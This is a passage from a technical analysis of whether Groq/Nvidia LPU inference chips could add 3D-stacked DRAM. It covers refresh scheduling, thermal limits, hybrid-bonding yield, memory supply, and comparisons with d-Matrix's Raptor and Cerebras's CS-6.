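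*On the Off-chip Memory Latency of Real-Time Systems* objects that a better controller can't remove the variation within the DDR chips themselves. It recommends RLDRAM, a type of DRAM designed for low latency. The objection is weaker for an LPU, which reads long runs of weights in a known order, than for a control program, which may need scattered addresses at short notice. RLDRAM also stores less data than DDR in the same area, which would weaken the case for giving up SRAM.

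The real-time designs generally guarantee an upper limit on the delay, while an LPU needs data to arrive on an exact cycle. A buffer that holds the data until that limit makes the delay fixed. Whether these designs would scale is harder to judge from this research, because their controllers manage a few ranks of ordinary memory, while a stacked LPU might have to coordinate tens of thousands of banks at 16 TB/s.

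### Groq's patents

Groq was working on predictable DRAM before the Nvidia deal. IPqwery's *Groq, Inc* lists a US patent that the company applied for in December 2023 and received in July 2025. The patent describes synchronising refresh and other maintenance with reads and writes so that they never overlap, which makes latency and bandwidth predictable. The two-bank schedule uses the same principle, although the patent's abstract doesn't mention banks taking turns.

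Two other patents, listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to GROQ, INC*, concern additional memory with fixed timing. One, granted in June 2024, describes a processor with a second memory made up of several banks and a controller that streams data from them to the processing elements. The other, from March 2025, describes a memory close to the processor that passes at least one whole row at a time to the stream registers. Reading whole rows would suit DRAM, but neither abstract specifies DRAM, and SRAM also has rows and banks.

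Groq also applied for a patent on having the compiler estimate a program's power use and temperature in advance. The compiler could then schedule extra cooling or insert idle cycles to keep the chip within a safe range. Igor Arsovski, who presented the LPX rack for Nvidia at Hot Chips, is one of the inventors. The abstract doesn't mention DRAM, but the same estimate could help a compiler choose the refresh rate. A simpler option is to always refresh at the faster rate, which reduces bandwidth.

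None of this amounts to a product plan, since companies patent many ideas they never build. The refresh patent could just as well apply to ordinary DRAM outside the processor, such as the DDR5 in today's LPX rack. Still, the patent makes it less likely that Groq's engineers saw DRAM's timing as a fundamental obstacle.

### Experts chosen at run time

In a mixture-of-experts model, the compiler can't determine which experts a token will use. It can still calculate how long reading them will take if all experts have the same size and the same layout across the banks. Then only the addresses change at run time, much as they do for the LPU's gather instruction in SRAM.

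In the two-bank schedule, each expert would need half its weights in bank A and half in bank B. Otherwise, the router might pick an expert in a bank that is refreshing. The banks would also have to swap partway through each read, so the compiler would need to fit the swaps to the model's layers.

The chip can't request an expert before the router has chosen it, so it can't read its weights ahead of time. If the compiler allows 440 cycles for the worst case in each of 80 layers, this adds 35 microseconds per token, or about 11% on top of the 324-microsecond minimum calculated earlier for a trillion-weight model on 13 LPUs. If the compiler also controls refresh, it only has to allow 28 cycles per layer, or about 2 microseconds per token. Scheduled refresh therefore helps mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, where reading ahead already hides the refresh pauses.

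Serving several users also makes the number of experts needed uncertain, because their tokens may share experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per layer for each token, so four users need at most 64. If the router picked experts evenly and independently, four users would need about 62 on average, and a schedule that always allowed for 64 would waste little time. With 64 users, the average would be about 613, but the schedule would have to allow for all 896. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, which widens the gap. Fixed timing therefore works much better with few users.

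If each LPU holds different experts, the schedule has to allow for one LPU holding all 16 experts that a token needs. Splitting every expert across all the LPUs avoids this, but makes reads shorter and less efficient.

### KV caches that keep growing

The KV cache is harder to schedule because both the amount of data and its address change. Patel and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving attention to GPUs. With Llama 3 70B, fifteen LPUs reading at 16 TB/s each would need about 6 microseconds per generated token to read the cache of a 4K-token conversation, and about 179 microseconds for a 128K-token conversation. A single schedule designed for 128K tokens would make the shorter conversation's reads take 179 microseconds too.

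For one user, Nvidia could compile 32 programs, one for every 4K tokens of conversation length, and waste at most about 6 microseconds per token. This doesn't work for groups of users, because eight conversations with 32 possible lengths each can form more than 60 million combinations, even ignoring order.

A more practical method is to divide the caches into equal blocks and repeat the same short schedule for each block. The length of every conversation, unlike the choice of experts, is known before work on the next token begins, so software could give all the chips the number of blocks and their addresses at the start of each token. The timing would vary between tokens but stay fixed within each one. Groq's software already does something similar with caches in SRAM, by sending the chips a description of the allocated memory at the start of a pass.

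The blocks would need the same layout across the banks, and the schedule would have to include time to write each new token's keys and values. A long conversation would also delay the other users in its batch unless the software grouped conversations of similar length.

Nvidia could avoid these problems by keeping attention and the KV cache on the GPUs, as it does for large models today, and using the stacked DRAM only for weights. But every layer would then still need a round trip between GPU and LPU, and much of the LPU's new capacity would go unused.

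## Heat, bonding and supply

Even with a workable schedule for the DRAM, Nvidia would have to manufacture the chip. The processor would heat the memory on top of it, a factory would have to bond the two without ruining too many of either, and Nvidia would need parts that are in short supply.

### How hot the memory can get

DRAM needs refreshing twice as often above 85 °C, and Li and colleagues limit their stacked designs to that temperature. *A3D-MoE* (2025), a proposal for running mixture-of-experts models on stacked chips, uses a limit of 95 °C, which it attributes to JEDEC.

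Above the lower temperature limit, the DRAM would still work, but refresh would take up about 10% of the bandwidth instead of 5% with the 19-group schedule described earlier. Above 95 °C, ordinary DRAM is outside its specification and may lose data. Processors can usually run hotter than that, so the memory sets the temperature limit for a stack.

Stacking raises the temperature because the heat from both chips has to leave through an area that used to serve only one. If the memory is on top, the processor's heat must also pass through the memory to reach the cooler.

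The Belgian research centre imec simulated an extreme case, with four HBM stacks of twelve DRAM dies each on top of a GPU. The GPU reached twice the temperature it had with the memory beside it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by imec, stands the DRAM dies on edge, with strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat upwards. *Tasa* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates four DRAM dies on a processor with 48 cores. All the temperatures in the table come from simulations.

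| Design | Peak temperature |
|---|---|
| imec, HBM beside the GPU | 69 °C |
| imec, 12-die HBM stacks on the GPU | 142 °C |
| imec, the same with every countermeasure | 71 °C |
| Chen and colleagues, DRAM dies lying flat on the GPU | 122 °C |
| Chen and colleagues, dies on edge with silicon strips, same capacity | 103 °C |
| He and colleagues, four DRAM dies on the processor | 89 °C |
| Helios, four DRAM dies on the processor | below 75 °C |

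He and colleagues report temperatures of about 356 to 362 °C, but these figures are evidently in kelvin, so the DRAM is at 83 to 86 °C and the processor at 89 °C.

imec's countermeasures included merging the memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed. The slower clock brought the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C but made training steps 28% slower. Diamond strips did more for Chen and colleagues than any change of layout, bringing a taller stack with 337 GB down to 87 °C, but diamond is an exotic material for a product due in 2028.

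Helios stays cool largely because it uses little power. By Li and colleagues' energy figures, arithmetic and memory reads at full speed use about 200 watts over 768 mm², or 0.26 watts per square millimetre. They also assume advanced liquid cooling. Other designs have higher power densities. The fastest ones in *DeepStack* stay under 0.8 watts per square millimetre, equivalent to a limit of 640 watts for an 800 mm² chip. *Stratum* (2025), the proposed accelerator with monolithic 3D DRAM, allows 45 watts for a 121 mm² processor under memory that uses 104 watts, for a combined 1.2 watts per square millimetre. Most of that heat comes from the DRAM.

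These densities limit how much bandwidth an LPU could have. Suppose it has 640 watts in total and uses half for memory. At 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 320 watts supports 45 to 61 TB/s. To match the LP30's 150 TB/s, the DRAM alone would need about a kilowatt, which is more than the 640-watt total and about as much as *Stratum*'s density would allow for memory and processor together.

At lower bandwidths, an LPU should be easier to cool than a GPU. Decode needs little arithmetic, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor in a stack at a low clock speed and voltage. With one user, one-byte weights and 16 TB/s of bandwidth, an LPU would do about 32 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of what the LP30 can do.

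Fixed timing makes overheating harder to manage, though. A GPU that gets too hot can lower its clock speed. An LPU that slowed down by itself would lose synchronization with the other 255 in its rack, so Nvidia would have to choose a speed that the hottest chip can sustain or slow all of them together.

Hot spots make this worse. In simulations by He and colleagues, the hot spots on a stacked processor differed by up to 11.1 °C, compared with 2.5 °C without stacking. Going from 24 to 72 cores raised the peak temperature by 23.3 °C with stacking and 15.3 °C without it. Moving the cores apart by half their width and height lowered the peak by 10.3 °C but made the area 2.25 times as large.

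### Memory above or below the processor

Nvidia could also put the DRAM underneath, so that the processor touches the cooler. A simple model shows how much this would help. If all heat leaves through the top, the DRAM layer furthest from the cooler has a temperature of roughly

$$T_{\text{above}} = T_0 + R_c(P_p + P_d) + R_s\left(P_p + \tfrac{1}{2}P_d\right)$$

$$T_{\text{below}} = T_0 + R_c(P_p + P_d) + \tfrac{1}{2}R_s P_d$$

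where $T_0$ is the coolant's temperature, $P_p$ and $P_d$ are the power of the processor and the DRAM, and $R_c$ and $R_s$ are the thermal resistances of the cooler and the DRAM stack. The first equation is for memory above the processor and the second for memory below it. The difference is $R_s P_p$, the temperature rise caused by pushing the processor's heat through the DRAM.

This can be tens of degrees for a tall stack, but it is small for a few layers. In the design by He and colleagues, the temperatures of the processor and the coolest DRAM die differ by only about 6 °C, so moving the memory below would cool its hottest layer by less than that. Most of the heating comes from the $R_c$ term, which is the same in both arrangements.

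Putting the memory underneath also means that the processor's power and all its external signals must pass through the DRAM in TSVs, which take space from memory cells. A 500-watt processor running at 0.8 volts draws more than 600 amperes. An LPU also has unusually many fast links to other chips. Patel and colleagues count 90 lanes per LP30, each running at 112 gigabits per second.

Designers haven't settled on whether to put the memory above or below the processor. Ma and Patterson list the choice as an open research question, and imec was studying GPUs on top of HBM in 2025. The chip company d-Matrix puts DRAM beneath the processor in its Raptor chip, according to *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026). For an LPU with one to four layers, heat alone doesn't determine which arrangement is better, and power delivery favours memory on top.

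### Hybrid bonding step by step

The bond between memory and processor also affects temperature. Chen and colleagues model a layer of solder bumps 13 µm thick, which would add 3.6 °C for every watt per square millimetre of heat crossing it. Hybrid bonding replaces the solder and the filler around it with a much thinner layer of copper and insulator. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) notes that this layer should conduct heat well, although the boundaries between materials matter more as the copper pads shrink.

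The process usually goes like this:

1. The factory covers each finished wafer with an insulator, such as silicon dioxide, and sets copper pads into it.
2. It polishes the surface until the insulator is flat to about a nanometre. The pads end up a few nanometres below it.
3. A plasma treatment and a rinse with water prepare the insulator to stick.
4. A machine lines up the two surfaces to within a fraction of a micrometre and brings them together at room temperature. The insulators stick on contact, while a tiny gap remains between the pads.
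5. The factory heats the pair, typically to a few hundred degrees. Copper expands more than the insulator, so the pads close the gap and fuse.
6. To add another layer, the factory grinds down the back of the upper chip until its TSVs are exposed, makes new pads there and starts again.

Dust is the main danger because a small particle between two rigid surfaces holds them apart over an area much wider than itself, breaking every connection there. Solder would flow around the particle. High temperatures during the heating step can also damage DRAM cells.

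The factory can bond whole wafers or individual chips. Bonding wafers is fast and precise, but each chip is bonded to whichever chip lies opposite it, even a faulty one. If the factory bonds individual chips, it can test them first and use only good ones, but cutting and handling them creates more dust.

### How yield falls with each layer

Yield is the share of finished products that work. If every chip going into the stack is good and each joint succeeds with probability $y$, a stack with $n$ joints has a yield of $y^n$.

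| Yield of each joint | 1 layer | 4 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 78% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 54% | 36% |

For the whole stack to reach a 90% yield, each joint needs a yield of 97.4% with four layers and 99.5% with twenty. By this measure, an LPU with a few layers is much easier to make than a tall HBM stack.

But the table treats all joints as equally risky, and an LPU's joints would be far larger. *Stratum* gives the area of an HBM3 base die as 121 mm², so a stack of 20 DRAM dies that size has about 2,400 mm² of bonded surface. Four layers across an 800 mm² LPU have 3,200 mm². If dust is the main cause of failure and lands at random, the four-layer LPU would fail more often than the 20-layer HBM stack. Assuming one fatal particle per 100 square centimetres, the yield would be 73% for the four-layer LPU, 79%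 for the HBM stack and 92% for an LPU with a single layer.

A failed joint can also cost more in an LPU, because it may ruin a large, expensive processor. The factory could limit the loss by building and testing the DRAM stack first and bonding the processor last, so that only one joint puts the processor at risk.

The DRAM dies would also have to be unusually large, unless the factory covered the processor with several smaller ones. Smaller dies make it easier to find working ones but slightly worsen cooling. In Chen and colleagues' edge-on design, they raised the peak temperature by 1 to 2 °C with silicon strips and by 5 to 6 °C with diamond strips, because the filler between the dies conducts heat poorly.

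### Does SK hynix's delay rule out 2028?

Jaesik Lee, a vice president for package engineering at SK hynix, said at Hot Chips on 23 August 2026 that hybrid bonding wouldn't be ready for HBM4E, so HBM5 would be the first HBM generation to use it. In September, Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix America, told a conference in San Jose that the company would not adopt it without a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years. He called these criteria non-negotiable, according to Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026).

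According to SemiAnalysis, SK hynix will supply DRAM for hybrid bonding in the LP40, which Nvidia plans for 2028. HBM5 may arrive at about the same time. Nvidia had planned to use HBM4E in its Rubin Ultra GPUs in the second half of 2027, so the next generation could come in 2028 or later.

SK hynix also has a reason to delay hybrid bonding in HBM that doesn't apply to an LPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026), an HBM stack can't be taller than 775 µm, the thickness of the processor wafer, because one cold plate has to touch both. Hybrid bonding would save height by removing the bumps, but SK hynix can still fit 16 layers under the limit with its present method by thinning the dies to about 50 µm and halving the gaps between them. The industry is also discussing raising the limit to 825–900 µm for 20-layer stacks,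 which could delay hybrid bonding again.

An LPU has no such height problem, since four 50 µm dies add only 0.2 mm. It would need hybrid bonding because solder can't easily provide enough connections. Nvidia would therefore lose much of the bandwidth if it used solder instead.

SK hynix might not do the critical bonding. TSMC would make the LP40's processor and already offers hybrid bonding, which AMD uses for its stacked cache. SK hynix could deliver DRAM with surfaces ready for bonding and let TSMC bond it to the processor. If the design used more than one layer of DRAM, someone would still have to bond those layers to each other.

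*Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* lists image sensors, flash memory, AMD's stacked cache and HBM among the uses of hybrid bonding. Given SK hynix's statements, listing HBM is premature, at least for that company's mass production. The other uses show that factories can do hybrid bonding in volume, but none involves DRAM covering an entire AI processor.

SK hynix is preparing its own lines. According to Tom's Hardware, industry sources said in March that it had ordered its first mass-production equipment, a single system worth about $15 million. Yu (2026) reported in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* that by July the company was evaluating a machine from the Korean supplier Hanwha Semitech on a production line. One system is enough to develop a process but not to supply millions of LPUs.

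So the delay doesn't rule out an LPU with bonded DRAM in 2028, especially one with a single layer of DRAM. Kim's lifetime requirement may be harder to meet, because DRAM on top of a processor would run hotter throughout its life than HBM beside the processor.

### The supply advantage of the LP30

The LP30 is easy to supply because it avoids the industry's main shortages. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity and HBM both limited production of AI processors. The LP30 needs neither, so Nvidia can sell it without making fewer GPUs. It also doesn't need advanced packaging.

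Samsung makes the chip on SF4X, a version of its 4-nanometre process. Samsung started with about 10,000 wafers a month, according to *엔비디아, '그록 3 LPX' 대량 양산 돌입…삼성전자·전기 수혜* (장, 2026), and an industry source said it planned more than 15,000 a month in 2027. Samsung's sister company Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the largest supplier of the board that connects each chip to the rest of the system.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the forecast of 10,000 LPX racks in 2027. About 60 chips the size of the LP30 fit on a wafer, so 15,000 wafers a month would yield up to 10.8 million chips a year, enough for 42,000 racks. Either the wafer estimate is too high or the rack forecast is too low, unless about three quarters of the chips are faulty.

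As reported, the LP40 would give up all of these advantages. It would use TSMC's N3P process and CoWoS-R packaging, and DRAM from SK hynix. Groq would also lose a selling point from its early years, that its chips were made and packaged entirely in the United States.

Still, each chip would hold much more of a model. A trillion eight-bit weights need 2,000 LP30s, or about 33 wafers before yield losses. Fifty LPUs with one DRAM layer each could hold the same model, using less than one processor wafer and a similar area of DRAM wafer. Operators would probably use more than 50 for speed, but even 500 would fit on nine processor wafers. Nvidia's Feynman GPUs are also due to move to TSMC's A16 process by 2028, which could free some 3-nanometre capacity.

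### DRAM in late 2026

DRAM is scarce and very profitable. The research firm TrendForce put the industry's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at more than $192.6 billion, 24.5% above the previous quarter, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). North American cloud companies drove prices up by ordering more server memory after signing multi-year contracts. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported that Samsung was still the largest maker but lost market share, while SK hynix grew fastest of the three largest makers.

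TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, an increase limited partly by long-term contracts that cap the price of almost half of all purchases. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the firm's forecasts for 2027, including increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter and at most 5% in each of the last two. Together, the quarterly forecasts would raise prices by 8 to 31% over 2027.

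Reports on DRAM supply differ. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing as makers add capacity and move to newer processes. Han's sources may be describing what is left for low-priority buyers. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that makers are moving capacity from PCs and phones to servers, and that even server demand exceeds supply.

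For an LPU, the availability of DRAM matters more than its price. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, a 20 GB layer of DRAM would cost $480 to $880, and enough DRAM to hold a trillion eight-bit weights would cost $24,000 to $44,000. Custom DRAM might cost more per gigabit than HBM4, but holding those weights in SRAM instead would take almost 2,000 additional LPUs.

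The quantity of DRAM would also be modest. With one layer per LPU, 2.5 million LPUs a year would take about 42,000 DRAM wafers before losses, and SK hynix processes hundreds of thousands a month. But the company had an 80% operating margin in the third quarter, according to 박, so it gives up a lot of profit whenever it moves capacity or engineers from its existing products. Nvidia would have to pay enough to make a custom chip worthwhile, or include it in a larger deal. Its multi-year agreement with SK hynix gives it a way to do that.

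Large buyers will probably keep competing for the same capacity. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Conditions in 2028 could be quite different, but memory makers decide on new factories and sign long-term contracts years ahead.

### SK hynix's search for designers

In July 2026, SK hynix advertised in San Jose for engineers to design DRAM-on-logic with US customers. The advert described the technology as mainly for on-device AI, meaning models that run on phones and other personal devices, according to IT之家's *消息称SK海力士在美招募DRAM-逻辑3D堆叠领域技术人才* (2026). Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix seeks US engineers for 3D stacked DRAM push*, also linked the hiring to on-device AI. This focus makes the hiring weaker evidence of preparation for the LP40, although Nvidia is a US customer with its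 headquarters nearby.

In *SK海力士启动招聘，与美国客户联合开发3D堆叠DRAM*, 张 named Apple and Qualcomm as possible customers and wrote that SK hynix was already working with a particular US company. 박 pointed out that the job advert named no customer, supply contract or production date. A phone chip is therefore the more natural explanation for the hiring, which is only weak evidence for an LPU.

张 described this as SK hynix's first recruitment drive specifically for DRAM-on-logic, which gives some idea of how far the company had got. If the same group designed the LP40's memory, it would have about two years to finish the design, test it and reach volume production. SK hynix may have another team working for Nvidia in Korea, but nobody has reported one.

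### What Samsung could lose or gain

Samsung has the most to lose from the reported plan. It should keep the LP35, which stays on its 4-nanometre process, but TSMC would make the next-generation LP40 and SK hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, would supply the memory. In August, 장's industry source called winning the next LPU the key question for Samsung. SemiAnalysis had said five months earlier that TSMC would make the LP40, so at least some people in the industry thought the order was still open. 전's October report doesn't name a factory.

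The immediate damage to Samsung might be limited. According to a ZDNet Korea headline in May, its 4-nanometre lines were fully booked through 2027, so other customers could take over some of the capacity. Losing Nvidia would still hurt, because Samsung's foundry has struggled to attract customers for its most advanced processes. Samsung also invested in Groq's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds.

Samsung could gain if Nvidia postponed the stacked DRAM. The simplest replacement for the LP40 would be another SRAM-based LPU, and Samsung already makes those. Samsung could also compete to make the stacked version. It is the only large company that makes DRAM, manufactures advanced processors for others and packages both, so it could bond the two without wafers having to move between companies. But Samsung has had trouble with its bonding schedule too. In May 2025, it publicly committed to using hybrid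 bonding in HBM4, and JEDEC's higher limit on stack height then removed the immediate need for it.

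## Other inference chips with stacked DRAM

Two other makers of SRAM-heavy inference chips, d-Matrix and Cerebras, have announced designs with DRAM directly above or below the processor. Neither sells one yet, but both have said more about their plans than Nvidia has.

Like Groq, the Californian startup d-Matrix began with chips that rely on SRAM. Its current card, Corsair, has 2 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to slides that d-Matrix (2025) showed at Hot Chips. It also has 256 GB of ordinary low-power DRAM, which delivers only 0.4 TB/s. A rack of 64 cards has 128 GB of SRAM, as much as an LPX rack. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that such a rack can run models with up to 100 billion weights entirely in SRAM. In *Going Vertical* (2026), d-Matrix wrote that this approach falls short for the largest reasoning models. The same argument for denser memory applies to the LPU.

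### Raptor puts the processor on top

d-Matrix's next chip, Raptor, stacks a processor die made on TSMC's N4 process on top of a custom DRAM die. Each card contains several of these stacks. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 32 GB of memory and about 100 TB/s of bandwidth per card. Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth* puts a memory bank at about 5.33 MB, so a DRAM die with 768 usable banks holds 4 GB and a card needs eight of them.

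d-Matrix quotes a bandwidth of 32.6 GB/s per square millimetre. At that density, 100 TB/s takes about 3,070 mm² of stacked silicon, about four times the area of an LPU. The table scales Raptor's memory to an 800 mm² chip.

| | Raptor card | 800 mm² chip with Raptor's memory | LP30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 32 GB | 8.3 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Bandwidth | 100 TB/s | 26 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Full reads per second | 3,100 | 3,100 | 300,000 |

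Raptor's memory would give an LPU about a sixth of its present bandwidth, which is within the range that the research designs suggest. It would have less than half the capacity of one DRAM layer in the test chip that Li and colleagues measured, but more than six times the bandwidth. A rack of 256 such LPUs would hold 2.1 TB, just enough to store the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model at eight bits each.

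The connections between the dies are 36 µm apart, a spacing typical of solder bumps and about twelve times that of the hybrid bonding in the study by Li and colleagues. A headline on d-Matrix's news page confirms the figure. At that spacing, a die of 383 mm², an eighth of the card's stacked area, has room for about 296,000 connections. If each of the 768 banks has its own 256-bit link, the data needs about 197,000 of those connections, each running at roughly 0.5 gigabits a second.

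Nvidia could therefore reach about 26 TB/s with one layer of DRAM and no hybrid bonding, so SK hynix's delay with that technique matters less than it appears. Much higher bandwidth at this spacing would require faster signals, because the data connections already take up two thirds of the available positions.

d-Matrix's comparisons with HBM need some care. It claims about 20 times the bandwidth per square millimetre, taking HBM's figure as roughly 1.5 GB/s. That figure seems to count every die in the stack, since 2,048 GB/s spread over twelve dies of 121 mm² comes to 1.4 GB/s per square millimetre. Counting only the area that the stack covers gives about 17 GB/s, and Raptor's advantage shrinks to a factor of two. HBM also needs that area beside the processor, though, while Raptor's DRAM is underneath it.

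The claimed energy saving has a similar problem. d-Matrix says Raptor uses 0.37 picojoules per bit, 13.5 times less than HBM, which implies 5 picojoules per bit for HBM. Elsewhere in the same talk, it used 2.4 picojoules for HBM, which would make Raptor's figure only 6.5 times lower. Raptor's figure also covers only moving data between the dies, which takes 296 watts at 100 TB/s. Li and colleagues' figures for a complete DRAM access would bring the total to about 530 to 700 watts per card.

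### Heat, refresh and faulty banks

d-Matrix says that liquid cooling can keep the DRAM below 100 °C if a stack with one DRAM layer uses no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. For an 800 mm² LPU, that would be 400 watts. Reading 26 TB/s would take about 140 to 180 watts of it, leaving more than half for the processor.

The company designed the memory to work at up to 105 °C, hotter than ordinary DRAM allows. At that temperature, the cells keep their data for only 4 milliseconds, compared with 32 at 85 °C, so they need refreshing eight times as often. d-Matrix says refreshing uses only 1.37% of the bandwidth. ServeTheHome attributes the low figure to a data layout that requires reading 16 to 32 times fewer rows. If the finished chip achieves this, refreshing would use much less than the 5 to 10% estimated earlier for an LPU with standard DRAM timings.

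Raptor also shows how custom DRAM can make it harder to read data at full speed. Its arithmetic units take data in 128-byte blocks, but each channel has three banks that deliver 32 bytes each, or 96 bytes per read. Using two reads for each block would fetch 192 bytes and waste a third of the bandwidth, so d-Matrix combines four reads, or 384 bytes, into three blocks. An LPU with the same DRAM would have this problem with its 320-byte lists, and its compiler could solve it by using ten reads for every three lists.

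Each DRAM die in Raptor has 840 banks, including 72 spares. Even a 1% fault rate would leave about eight bad banks on a die, and throwing away every stack with a bad bank would be too expensive. Raptor's wiring can skip a faulty bank and shift the neighbouring banks along, so all channels stay the same. That would be particularly useful for an LPU, because chips with different faults could still run the same schedule.

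### How far Raptor has come

d-Matrix first built a test chip, Pavehawk, which puts a processor die made on TSMC's N5 process on top of DRAM, according to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Pavehawk Brings 3DIMC to Challenge HBM4 for AI Inference*. In August 2025, d-Matrix's *Blazing the Trail Toward More Scalable, Affordable AI with 3DIMC* announced that the chip was working in the lab after more than two years of development. By March 2026, the company had tested it at different voltages and temperatures and measured about 0.4 picojoules per bit in the worst cases. Raptor's energy figure therefore has some support from real silicon.

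Raptor is behind schedule. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that d-Matrix planned to release it in 2026. In September 2026, d-Matrix (2026) said it expected to send the finished design to the factory by the end of the year and to have the first racks available in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Its speeds are still projections. HotHardware reports 785 tokens a second for each of 32 users running Kimi K3, presumably on a full rack. A rack of 72 cards would hold 2.3 TB, enough for the model's 1.4 TB of weights and a large KV cache. At 785 tokens a second, each token takes 1.27 milliseconds, but a card can read its entire memory in 0.32 milliseconds. If all the cards read at once, memory reads would take at most a quarter of the time per token. The main limit would be something other than memory bandwidth, as in the Hot Chips test of the LPX rack.

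HotHardware also mentions up to four layers of DRAM, but the 32 GB in d-Matrix's presentation is for a single layer.

### Cerebras and the wafer that can't grow

Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into chips. Its current processor, the WSE-3T, has 44 GB of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 43,000 TB/s, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The SRAM per wafer grew from 18 GB in the first generation to 40 GB and then 44 GB, according to PulseAugur, which collects posts by SemiAnalysis. The processor already fills the wafer and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so Cerebras can add SRAM only by reducing the area used for arithmetic.

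Kimi K3 needs 59 of these wafers, according to *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026). Each of the model's 93 layers takes up about 16 GB. In 69 of the layers, attention needs only a small, fixed-size store per request, so two layers fit on a wafer and all 69 take 35 wafers. The other 24 layers need a growing KV cache and get a wafer each. The roughly 28 GB left on each of those 24 wafers limits how many requests the system can handle at once.

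On 25 August 2026, Cerebras announced CS-6, a future system that combines SRAM and arithmetic on a wafer with 3D-stacked DRAM (*Ultrafast Frontier Inference*, 2026). The company has worked on it since 2024 and promises a system about a tenth of the size for the same model. It gives no figures for capacity, bandwidth or power, and no release date. Its next system, CS-5, is due in 2027, so the stacked DRAM will probably not arrive before 2028.

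The promised tenfold reduction in size, from 59 wafers to about six, looks achievable. One layer of DRAM as dense as Raptor's would add about 480 GB to each wafer, so six wafers would have about 2.9 TB of DRAM, slightly more than the 2.6 TB of SRAM on the 59 wafers.

Cerebras might not lose speed on such a model by using stacked DRAM. DRAM with Raptor's bandwidth per area would deliver about 1,500 TB/s per wafer, a twenty-ninth of the SRAM's rate. If one wafer works at a time and reads evenly across its whole area, reading Kimi K3's 52 GB per token would take about 35 microseconds, compared with 1 from SRAM. But Chieng puts each transfer between wafers at about 2 microseconds, so going from 59 wafers to six would save about 106 microseconds. An LPU has much less to gain because its chips exchange data faster and each has far less area for reading DRAM.

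Tom's Hardware reports that the DRAM will sit on top of the wafer. Cerebras hasn't said how it will join the two, but the posts on PulseAugur say it has already shown a DRAM wafer hybrid-bonded to its processor. Bonding whole wafers would require a way around bad joints. At the rate used earlier for the LPU, one fatal particle per 100 square centimetres, only about 1% of wafer pairs would have no fatal particles. Cerebras's processor already routes around faults by using only 900,000 of its 970,000 cores, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026).

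Heat may be a harder problem. Xie and colleagues say the wafer in the earlier CS-3 uses 25 kilowatts, or 0.54 watts per square millimetre, and needs cooling water at about 21 °C. That power density is already slightly above the limit d-Matrix gives for its own stack, and Cerebras says the current CS-4 can deliver nearly twice as much power. CS-6 would need a lower power density or much better cooling.

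### The designs side by side

PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship custom DRAM in 2027 that is hybrid-bonded to processors (Downing, 2026, *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*). This DRAM is for devices outside data centres, so it is a weaker parallel to the LPU, but it shows that SK hynix won't be the only supplier of stacked DRAM. Li and colleagues also cite an older chip, built for recommendation systems, whose hybrid-bonded DRAM stores 64 megabits per square millimetre. Raptor's memory is only about 30% denser.

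| | Raptor | CS-6 | Test chip of Li and colleagues | LP40, as reported in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the DRAM | Below the processor | Above the processor | Stacked with the processor | Not given |
| Joint | Face to face, 36 µm spacing | Not announced; hybrid bonding shown | Hybrid bonding | Hybrid bonding |
| SRAM | Stays | Stays, amount unknown | 64 MB | Stays |
| DRAM capacity | 32 GB per card | Not given | 80 GB per chip | Not given |
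| DRAM bandwidth | 100 TB/s per card | Not given | 16 TB/s per chip | Not given |
| Stage | Design nearly finished; racks due late 2027 | In development | Working silicon | Planned for 2028 |

All of these designs still use SRAM. d-Matrix calls Raptor's upper die an "SRAM compute chip". ServeTheHome interprets the CS-6 plan as using less SRAM per wafer to make room for more arithmetic circuits. Nvidia could also do this.

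### Reasons to stay with HBM or SRAM

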